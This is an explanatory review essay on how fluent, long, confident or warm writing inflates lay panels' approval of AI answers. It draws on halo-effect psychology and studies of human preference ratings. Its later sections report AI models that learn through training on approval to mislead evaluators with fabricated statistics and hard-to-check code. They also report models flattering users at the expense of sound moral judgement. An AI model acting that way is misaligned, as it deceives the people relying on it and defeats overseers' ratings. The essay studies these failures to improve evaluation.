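# How fluency, politeness and persona raise lay approval of AI behaviour

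## What a panel's approval is meant to show, and what a halo effect is

Stakeholder validation means asking people outside an AI developer whether a model's behaviour reflects values they accept. These people are usually lay raters, who read and judge the model's answers without special training in the subject. Developers and public bodies use these panels because nobody has an answer key for how a model should handle politics, religion or personal morality. However, research on human judgement has found that people who like one quality of a person or text tend to think better of its other qualities too, which is called the halo effect. Raters may therefore approve of an answer's values because it reads well or sounds kind.

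OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how such an exercise works. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and gave each of them between 5 and 20 prompts for which the ideal reply is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants ranked four candidate answers and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had its own model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that they largely agree with the Spec.

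In a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) printed one of its prompts, from an imaginary manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Suppose most of a panel gives the top rank to an answer that refuses and explains the law. The usual inference is that the panel finds the values expressed in the answer acceptable. That holds only if the panel was responding to those values. Each answer also had a length, a layout, a tone and a degree of confidence, any of which could have moved it up or down the ranking. Participants did notice tone, since the criteria they favoured for this prompt included a neutral, non-judgmental manner that neither scolds nor applauds the manager.

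OpenAI produced three of the four answers to represent different opinions on the best reply and added one from GPT-4o, an earlier model. Its account doesn't describe any step to make the four alike in length or tone, or list writing style among the limitations. OpenAI does say that earlier training on data about human preferences probably influences how the ranking model interprets the Spec. If that training also taught the model to prefer the prose people like, some of the 80% could be agreement about prose, but the figure alone isn't enough to tell whether any of it is.

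### Substance, style and persona

Approval here means any favourable judgement a rater records, whether a score, a choice between two answers, agreement or trust. Substance is the claims, recommendations, refusals and reasons in an answer. Style is anything that can change while the substance stays the same, such as wording, length, layout and tone.

Two invented replies to the manager illustrate the distinction. A plain one might read: "No. Rejecting candidates because they are women is illegal. Score everyone against the same written criteria." A warm one might read: "Hiring for a senior role is stressful, and I can see you want to get it right. I can't help with this, though, because rejecting candidates for being women is illegal. You can score everyone against the same written criteria instead." Both replies refuse, give the same reason and offer the same advice, so none of these can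 explain why a rater might score the warm reply higher on whether its values are acceptable.

Even in a constructed example, manner can't be fully separated from substance. "I can see you want to get it right" credits the manager with a decent motive, which a strict reader could call a claim, and some raters will think that whether to be kind or severe towards such a person is a moral question. Still, the two replies are far closer in substance than most pairs of answers that panels compare.

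A model that writes warmly in every exchange acquires a persona, a consistent character shown through its tone, self-description and manner. Raters who have come to see the model as patient and considerate may bring that impression to its next answer before they read it.

### Where the idea of a halo comes from

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the halo effect its name. His paper *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) starts from a 1915 study of employees at two large industrial corporations. Estimates of a man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were closely correlated, to much the same degree for every pair of qualities. Superiors' ratings of army officers showed the same pattern. For one group of three raters, the average correlation of physique with intelligence was .31, with leadership .39 and with character .28, on a scale where 0 means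 no relation and 1 a perfect one.

These numbers are not very large, but Thorndike was troubled partly by how similar they were, since it is hard to see why a good physique should predict character nearly as well as it predicts intelligence. He inferred that raters formed a general feeling that the man was rather good or rather inferior, and let it influence every particular judgement.

Correlated ratings can't prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really go together. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, a critical review from 1993, argued that researchers had not managed to separate "true halo", a real link between qualities, from the illusory halo that raters add. It proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated sets of videotapes in which the real links between qualities varied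 widely, but the correlations in their ratings followed those links only weakly. This fits Thorndike's suspicion that much of the pattern comes from the rater, and it confirms that correlated ratings are a poor way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

In an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) told 118 University of Michigan students that the study compared quick impressions of teachers with the ratings of students who had taken a whole course. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly pronounced accent in English. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who welcomed discussion and set papers that students seemed to like. The other half saw him play a cold teacher who allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the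 reading.

The students liked him more in the warm version, as planned, with an average rating of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.18 for the cold version. They then rated his looks, mannerisms and accent, which were supposed to be the same in both versions.

| Attribute | Students who saw the warm teacher | Students who saw the cold teacher | t value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | Substantial majority found it appealing | Substantial majority found it irritating | 4.71 |
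| Mannerisms | Majority found them appealing | Ratings much less favourable | 4.06 |
| Accent | About half found it appealing | Overwhelming majority found it irritating | 3.78 |

A t value compares a difference with the scatter in the data, and with this many students a value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The man might have smiled more when he was playing warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. These students could not hear his accent, so the check does not rule out that he spoke more harshly in the cold version.

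The students did not notice this effect. When the experimenters asked 34 of them whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said it had not. The experimenters asked another 56 whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected their liking for him. Those who had seen the cold teacher said these traits had lowered it, which is roughly the opposite of what the experiment had arranged. Asking panel members whether good prose swayed them is therefore a weak safeguard. Nisbett and Wilson drew a similar lesson for blind review, that even honest people's assurances that they can judge independently deserve suspicion.

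The result may not fully carry over to AI answers. The experiment used one instructor and one pair of tapes, and the tapes differed largely in what he said. His cold answers described a way of teaching that many students would dislike on its merits. The substance of his answers therefore affected how students judged his surface traits, whereas the worry about panels is that surface traits will affect how they judge substance. An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to the panel case. Male students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, and the effect was especially strong when the essay was poor.

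Later studies of warm and cold teachers support the general pattern without repeating the 1977 design. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him as more effective and more humorous than students who had heard that he was cold. *A "classic" revisited* used invented descriptions of real psychology instructors and found strong differences before the students had met them. Those students had only the description to go on, so they were guessing at the rest. Nisbett and Wilson made the stronger claim that a general impression can change how people judge something they can see or hear for themselves. A panel member with the full text of an answer on screen is making that kind of judgement.

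An AI answer would benefit from a halo effect if people's judgement of one quality, such as its friendliness or how easy it is to read, favourably influenced their separate judgement of what it recommends. Psychologists call this ease of reading "processing fluency".

### A simple model of a rating

A short equation keeps the possible influences apart:

*rating = response to substance + response to style + noise*

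Noise is everything else, such as a rater's mood or a misread sentence. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply a fuller equation of the same additive form to PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Their equation gives each measurable feature of an answer its own weight and adds terms for the conversation, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

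The equation shows why nobody can tell from a single rating whether it is inflated. Suppose the warm reply to the manager averages 74 out of 100. That average could come from raters who think very highly of its substance and don't care about its tone, or from raters who think moderately well of its substance and add a generous bonus for tone. Suppose a similar group of raters then gives the plain reply an average of 66. Both replies have the same substance, so subtracting one average from the other cancels that term, and with enough raters the noise averages out. The remaining eight points are the effect of style.

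Approval of the warm reply is then inflated by eight points relative to the plain one. The figure is relative because every answer has some style, so there is no neutral baseline to measure from. It would be equally fair to say that bluntness lowered approval of the plain reply by eight points. Comparing the warm reply with a curt reply that helps the manager discriminate would not give this figure, because both substance and style would differ.

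Adding the terms up also assumes that a style adds the same number of points whatever the substance. Landy and Sigall's study suggests otherwise, since the writer's supposed looks mattered more when the essay was bad. A crossed design, which pairs every substance with every style, can test the assumption. For example, raters could judge a good and a bad answer, each in a plain and a warm version. If warmth adds eight points to the good answer's average rating and fifteen to the bad one's, the model needs an extra term for the combination of style and substance.

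### Three kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Experiments that change only style provide the strongest evidence because they compare answers with the same substance. The researcher rewrites an answer in a different style and randomly assigns raters to versions. The main weakness is that rewriting can also change the substance. If "this is illegal" becomes "this may raise legal concerns", the claim is softer and the experiment no longer isolates style. A careful study therefore checks that the reasons and recommendations are unchanged.

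A researcher can also put a false statement into a well-written answer and count how many raters catch it. Approving that statement is a mistake whatever the rater's tastes, so the result is fairly easy to interpret. But raters may miss the error because they don't know the subject. To show that the prose caused the miss, the researcher would have to test a plainer version with the same error. Moral questions are harder to test this way, because people seldom agree on what would count as an error. In the reply to the manager, a researcher could plant a false account of employment law much more easily than a false value.

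Regression on existing ratings is the cheapest method and gives the weakest evidence. It estimates how the rating changes with each measured feature, such as word count, when the other measured features stay constant. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues compared the scores that the same rater gave to different answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals (a typical gap in length) scored 5.56 points higher. Answers with a similar increase in lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher, and those with a similar increase in refusal language and AI disclaimers scored 2.14 points lower.

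The 5.56 points for length may partly reflect content rather than padding, because longer answers usually contain more information and the analysis could adjust only for the content it measured. It measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalized words per hundred words, but this count had almost no relation to how factual people found the answers they preferred. People did see longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been right, if those answers contained more facts, or length may have produced a halo effect. In later turns of the conversations, where people compared two answers from the same model, the figure for length fell to 1.84. Perhaps two answers from the same model differ less in content, so that differences in length reflect less of it, but this can't be confirmed from votes already cast.

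## Fluent, long and confident answers

Ease of reading, length and expressed certainty often appear together in AI answers, and researchers have run experiments on each. Each could raise approval for a different reason. Readers may take ease of reading as a sign that a text is true, treat a long answer as proof of knowledge, or assume that someone who sounds sure has good reason to be. The evidence is fairly good for length and certainty but shaky for ease of reading, even though psychologists have studied it longest.

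### Ease of reading

Many things make a sentence easier to process, including short words, clear print and having seen it before. None of these makes its claim more likely to be true. But readers may notice this ease, called processing fluency, without noticing its cause. The usual explanation in psychology is that they then use it as a cue when deciding what to believe.

The cleanest test changes only how visible the words are. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in clearly visible blue or red on a white screen, and others in fainter green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often. Colour has no bearing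 on geography, so only style can explain the difference. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, raises its judged truth by about half a standard deviation.

Even this small effect may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies of colour contrast, one of them preregistered, with its plan fixed before data collection. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. A sudden switch between faint and clear statements made no difference either, although an earlier experiment had found that it did. When the researchers pooled their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought. Someone running a panel can probably worry less about fonts and screen contrast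 than about wording.

How ease affects belief may also depend on what people have learned to expect. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that readers trust statements that are easy to process because they have found that ease and truth tend to go together. In one experiment, a training phase reversed that link, and participants became less inclined to believe statements they found easy. In another, participants learned the reversed link from colour contrast and applied it to statements that felt easy because they had seen them before. People who have been misled by polished but false AI answers might likewise learn to trust polish less, although these experiments did not test whether people unlearn the habit during ordinary reading.

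Small changes of wording can change how much people agree with a statement, even when its meaning stays the same. "A is more than B" and "B is less than A" describe the same order, yet in seven studies by Skylark (2021) people agreed more with the first form and thought it more likely to be true. Skylark tested whether people prefer this form because it is easier to process. FORRT's *Less is more*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed, so it is unclear whether ease is the reason.

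#### Needlessly long words

AI answers differ more in vocabulary than in how the text looks. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates whether they had ever used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and 86.4% said they had. He then tested whether the tactic works.

Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements by graduate school applicants and made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. For a moderately complex version, he replaced every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence. Decision and confidence were combined into a score from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The originals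 averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the highly complex ones −2.1. Students also found the complex versions harder to understand. When Oppenheimer controlled for that difficulty, the correlation between complexity and acceptance weakened from −.24 to −.14.

Mechanical word swaps could have produced bad English, so he next tested complexity that he had not created himself. In a second experiment, 39 students read a paragraph by Descartes in one of two published translations and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Those who read the simpler translation gave higher ratings, both when they were told the author was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6) and when they were told the author was anonymous (4.7 against 4.0). Descartes's name raised the rating about twice as much as the simpler wording did. In a third experiment, 85 students read part of a sociology dissertation abstract,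 either in the original or with its long words mechanically replaced by shorter ones. They rated the author as more intelligent after reading the simplified version (4.80 against 4.26, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations), whereas the rating should have fallen if mechanical replacement only damages prose.

The statistics are weaker than the paper implies. It reports all three differences as significant at the usual .05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty. But under the ordinary two-sided test, the printed values give probabilities of about .09 for the admission essays, .06 for Descartes and almost exactly .05 for the dissertation. Three experiments with effects in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, but the true effect could be much smaller than 0.44.

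Two further experiments showed that a hard-to-read font also made writers seem less intelligent, but that readers overcorrected when they noticed an obvious and irrelevant reason for the difficulty. Their judgements then shifted in the opposite direction. An organiser who warns a panel not to be influenced by layout might therefore cause a similar overcorrection.

AI answers may not follow Oppenheimer's pattern. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either in short words, as if to a child, or in the technical language of an expert. Crowd workers gave the complex answers slightly higher marks, and across all the answers complexity correlated with overall quality at 0.53. The two findings are compatible, because Oppenheimer's long words added nothing, whereas a model told to write as an expert may include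 more of what an expert would say. When the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves, they found fewer factual errors in the complex ones. Readers may therefore dislike needless difficulty but respect difficulty that seems to come from the subject.

#### The Dr Fox lecture

Delivery can win approval for empty content. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, and had him lecture on the use of game theory in medical education, a subject he knew nothing about. They coached him to be lively and charming while he filled the talk with contradictions, irrelevant remarks and invented terms. Fifty-five people, including psychiatrists, psychologists and educators, heard the lecture or watched it on film, and most gave favourable answers to a questionnaire about it.

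The study didn't compare the lecture with the same nonsense delivered in a dull voice, or with a sound lecture delivered in the same lively one, so it can't show how much the charm added. Charm also combines fluency, humour, confidence and warmth, and the film doesn't separate their effects.

In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original Dr Fox film to several groups of students, who again approved of the lecture. Peer and Babad also asked directly whether the students had learned anything, which the original questionnaire had not done. The students had enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned much. A panel asked a general question, such as how good an answer is, might likewise be reporting that the answer was pleasant to read. That approval misleads a developer who treats it as agreement with what the answer recommends.

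### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared how heavily people penalize factual errors and flaws of presentation by planting both in answers to 40 general questions that need no special expertise. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write twelve kinds of answer to each question, and corrected by hand any that didn't follow instructions. Some answers contained minor errors, which were invented names or wrong numbers, and others contained major ones, which were false facts and bad advice. One of the latter recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Other sets had spelling or grammatical mistakes but no factual errors. Each kind of answer had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

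The raters saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States, who between them judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who judged 200 of the pairs. They turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. All kinds of answer start at 1,000 points and gain or lose points as they win or lose. If *R* stands for a rating, the expected score of answer A against answer B is

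*1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

where a win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points thus means an expected score of about 64%.

| Flaw in the answer | Crowd, about 100 words | Crowd, about 50 words | Experts, about 100 words | Experts, about 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
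| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

The crowd penalized brevity most. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while several major factual errors lowered a full-length answer's rating by only 66. At these ratings, the long answer with major errors has an expected score of 58% against the short correct one. The experts deducted 270 points for major errors, about twice their penalty for brevity, and clearly preferred the short correct answer.

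Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd did this for full-length answers, but rated those with major errors only ten points above ungrammatical ones, which is nearly an even split. The experts did it only for answers with one minor error. They rated answers with several major errors 216 points below ungrammatical ones of the same length.

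Small gaps in the table deserve little weight. The crowd rated short answers with one minor error 32 points above short answers with none. Chance could easily explain this, or an invented detail, such as the name of a meditation teacher, may have made a short answer look better informed. The expert figures are even less precise, because some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons.

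The crowd workers probably knew enough to reject ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. They may have skimmed, even though the interface made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language, but this barely helped the crowd. On accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct answers scored 963. This result suggests that if developers add a question about values to the form, people who haven't read closely will answer it much as they answer the other questions.

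### Length, certainty and what readers think a model knows

Wu and Aji's short answers also had room for fewer suggestions, so raters may have preferred the long ones for their substance. A study can avoid this problem by asking people whether they think an answer is correct, then checking whether the longer version made their judgements more accurate.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read language models' explanations for their answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from fields such as science and history or short trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and PaLM 2 from Google, all now old.

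Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer by the probability it assigns to that answer. Users don't normally see this probability and must judge the answer from its text. Steyvers and colleagues compared the model's confidence with users' confidence in two ways.

The *calibration gap* concerns whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, their confidence is off by 30 points. To find the calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into bands by confidence and averaged such differences:

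*calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|*

The calibration gap is the amount by which this error is larger for people than for the model.

The *discrimination gap* concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A person who is 20 points too sure of everything is badly calibrated but can still discriminate well.

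Participants did poorly on both measures when they read the models' ordinary explanations. They were mostly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Their AUC was 0.589 for GPT-3.5, 0.602 for PaLM 2 and 0.592 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.751, 0.746 and 0.781 for the models' own confidence. The models' internal probabilities thus contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but participants got very little of it from the explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better calibrated on it than the others.

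#### Longer explanations

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions contained only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasons. Participants saw each question once, in one of the nine versions.

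Their confidence rose with length at both steps, from the bare sentence to short explanations and from short explanations to long ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. Values above 10 count as strong evidence. The factor was above 100 for the first step and 25 for the second.

All the versions defended the answer the model had already chosen, so the extra words couldn't make the answer more accurate. They could still have helped by exposing weak reasoning, but people who read a hundred words of reasons were more convinced and no better at spotting mistakes. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 moderately favours no difference between them.

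The participants reasonably trusted a claim more when it came with reasons. But a language model can produce reasons for a wrong answer almost as readily as for a right one, and the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to tell the two apart. In the multiple-choice experiments, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right less often than the model.

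#### Confident wording

Expressed certainty had an even more consistent effect. Participants were more confident in answers that began with "I am sure" than in those that began with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when the model wrote that it was not sure. The Bayes factor was above 100 for each step down in certainty, with all three models.

Such a phrase is partly a matter of style, but it is also a claim about how reliable the answer is, and that claim can be accurate or inaccurate. In the experiment, however, every question appeared with all three levels of certainty, whatever the model's actual confidence. It was sensible for participants to follow the wording, but the researchers had made it uninformative about whether the answer was reliable.

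Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the model's wording matched its confidence. They set two cut-offs on the model's internal probability. The model should write that it is not sure below the lower cut-off, somewhat sure between the two, and sure above the higher one. They applied this rule to the responses they already had, keeping only those in which a participant had happened to see the wording it required.

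In this subset, participants' calibration error fell for all three models, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the second improvement was moderate for PaLM 2 (Bayes factor 6.48) and stronger for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini (both above 100). Participants still did not match the models' own confidence on either measure, but both gaps narrowed considerably. Their own answers to the questions did not improve. They could now recognize doubtful answers but didn't know enough to find better ones.

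The subset comes from an experiment in which wording and confidence were unrelated overall, so it can't show how people would behave after weeks with a model whose expressions of doubt were dependable. They might learn to rely more on those expressions. They might also rate the model lower, which this study can't rule out because participants weren't asked which answers they preferred.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

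Hosking and colleagues did collect preferences. In addition to the simple and complex styles, they created assertive and cautious ones by giving the models hidden instructions either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The models, which dated from 2023 or earlier, wrote product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles. One group of crowd workers rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked its errors, and a third rated its assertiveness.

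The researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer places where an answer misrepresented the material in the request. This gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

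The design has a weakness, because a hidden instruction to sound uncertain changes what a model writes as well as how it writes it. With this instruction, the share of answers that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left the refusals out of their main comparison, but other differences in content remained. Their own annotations help with this because they show how far crowd workers missed the errors in each kind of answer. However, the annotators knew what the study was about, and the researchers acknowledge that these ratings are not strictly unbiased.

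Crowd workers' estimates of factual errors did not differ significantly between simple and complex answers. A confident tone, unlike sophisticated vocabulary, therefore seems to make people less alert to errors.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which is high for ratings by separate groups of people. The correlation doesn't show whether confident answers get higher ratings or better answers strike people as more confident. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained extensively on human preferences, gave answers that sounded more assertive than other models' answers of similar quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

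An attention check in the same research produced something close to a halo effect in the strict sense. The crowd workers occasionally saw an answer to a different request, and they rightly marked it down for relevance. But they also judged it more likely to contain factual errors and to contradict itself, although neither fault depends on the request and the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms. They seem to have decided that the answer was bad and then seen other faults in it. The same tendency could favour an answer that makes a good first impression.

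### When training rewards approval

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the style. But developers train models on human approval, which can make any feature that wins approval more common, even one that nobody chose. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

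Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes answers better or only more convincing. They used two small models of seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages of text, picking one of two options and arguing for it, and the other wrote computer programs. They trained the reading model twice, once with ratings predicted from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers, and once with ratings predicted from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which imitated the checks people tend to run.

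They then recruited 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, and 10 students with programming experience. The evaluators judged whether answers from before and after the training were correct, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten minutes to judge a program. For reading questions, they could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat fewer words). Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

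| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers judged correct before training | Wrong answers judged correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. For a fair comparison, Wen and colleagues calculated the last two columns only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators were no less careful with the trained models. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran more tests on them.

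Training in Wen and colleagues' study changed the reasons in the answers as well as the tone, so the study did not isolate the effect of style. Before training, the reading model often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently and invented evidence that fitted its argument. In one case it supported a wrong answer with fabricated statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Those statistics were substance, not style, so rewriting the answer more plainly would not have removed them.

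Text that is hard to read can also win approval, if the difficulty stops people from finding its errors. Training made the incorrect programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on a handful of tests they wrote themselves, and the flawed programs often passed them all.

Every AI answer in these experiments came from a model that is now at least two years old. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on such questions, so a reader who trusts a fluent and confident answer will be right more often than these participants were, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find. The error rates above are therefore not estimates for current models. Readers' limited time and knowledge have probably changed less than the models have.

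Wen and colleagues also used the same training method with a reward for actual correctness. The resulting model answered more questions correctly and misled the evaluators far less often when it was wrong. The earlier reward, an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, was therefore probably the cause of the misleading answers. Developers can reward correctness instead of approval when a question has a known answer, but not for the moral and political questions on which they consult panels.

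## Politeness, warmth and persona

Developers deliberately shape the manner in which language models address their users, because millions of people now use these models for advice and company. Experiments on manner give less consistent results than experiments on length. A conversational tone has raised trust in false medical claims, but sympathetic chatbots have also put customers off. Some of what seems like friendliness is a change in what the answer recommends.

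### Courtesy, care, character and agreement

Suppose someone asks a model, "I read my sister's diary because I was worried about her. Was that wrong?" The reply could contain any of these lines.

| Feature | What it is | Example line |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Courtesy in the wording | "Thank you for telling me. May I ask what worried you?" |
| Warmth | Expressed care for the person | "You must have been frightened for her, and I'm sorry." |
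| Persona | A consistent character | "As always, I'll take this slowly and tell you where I'm unsure." |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound advice | "You did nothing wrong. Anyone who loved her would have read it." |

Politeness and warmth often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A letter from a tax office can be polite without showing any care, and close friends can comfort each other without much courtesy. A persona takes longer to notice, because users get to know a character over many conversations and see only a little of it in one line.

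A model could be more or less polite, warm or in character and still give the same verdict on the diary, but sycophancy affects the verdict. "Reading the diary was justified" excuses an invasion of privacy, however flatly it is worded. Removing the sycophancy would mean changing that moral judgement. A warm reply can also give the opposite verdict: "You must have been frightened for her. It was still a breach of her trust, and you should tell her."

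Recognizing sycophancy also requires a view of what a good answer would have been, which counting thank-yous does not. For example, "Reading the diary was justified" might be sound advice if the sister had hinted that she might harm herself.

Sycophancy is partly stylistic, since a compliment such as "What a thoughtful question" commits the model to very little. It can also avoid an explicit verdict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and a model that replies "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user but still reassures them. They call this social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of a person's actions, perspectives or self-image.

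### Flattery in a warm or a neutral voice

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families, and found that social sycophancy was common. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. When readers had voted against the person who posted, the models still took that person's side 51% of the time. Newer models may be more or less sycophantic.

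The researchers used a crossed design with 804 participants in the United States to separate the effects of flattery and tone. Each participant imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas from the forum. They then read a reply that took their side or agreed with the Reddit voters, written in either a warm, informal, human-like voice or a neutral, machine-like one. Afterwards, they wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends.

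Participants who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves about 62% higher on being in the right and were about 28% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Tone had no significant effect on either rating, alone or combined with flattery. This is fairly good evidence that any effect of tone was small. Flattery raised participants' ratings of being in the right by 2.07 points (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39). The estimate for tone came from the same 804 people and should be about as precise, so an effect much larger than a third of a point would probably have shown up.

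Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated sycophantic replies as better in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. These preferences persisted when the researchers controlled for tone, so an organizer could remove every warm phrase from a set of answers and still find that people prefer the ones that flatter them. The null result for tone concerns only what participants thought of their own conduct, so it doesn't show whether warmth raises people's ratings of a reply.

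In a more realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The sycophantic version made them about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. These effects were smaller than in the imagined dilemmas, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own quarrels.

In all three of the paper's experiments, participants received the flattery themselves. A panel member who reads a stranger's exchange is more like the Reddit voters, who had no stake in the quarrel and condemned the person who posted. Such a reader may recognise the flattery, or may find it kind and approve of it. The effect of flattery could depend on the panel's design. In OpenAI's exercise, participants ranked answers to prompts they had been given, so the answers weren't addressed to them. When people score their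 own conversations with a model, the model can flatter the person who will judge it.

### A conversational assistant with false health advice

A friendly manner can also make false statements more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, an experiment published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* in 2026, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked a sample question and received an answer containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and much plainer for others. Everyone then rated how credible it was.

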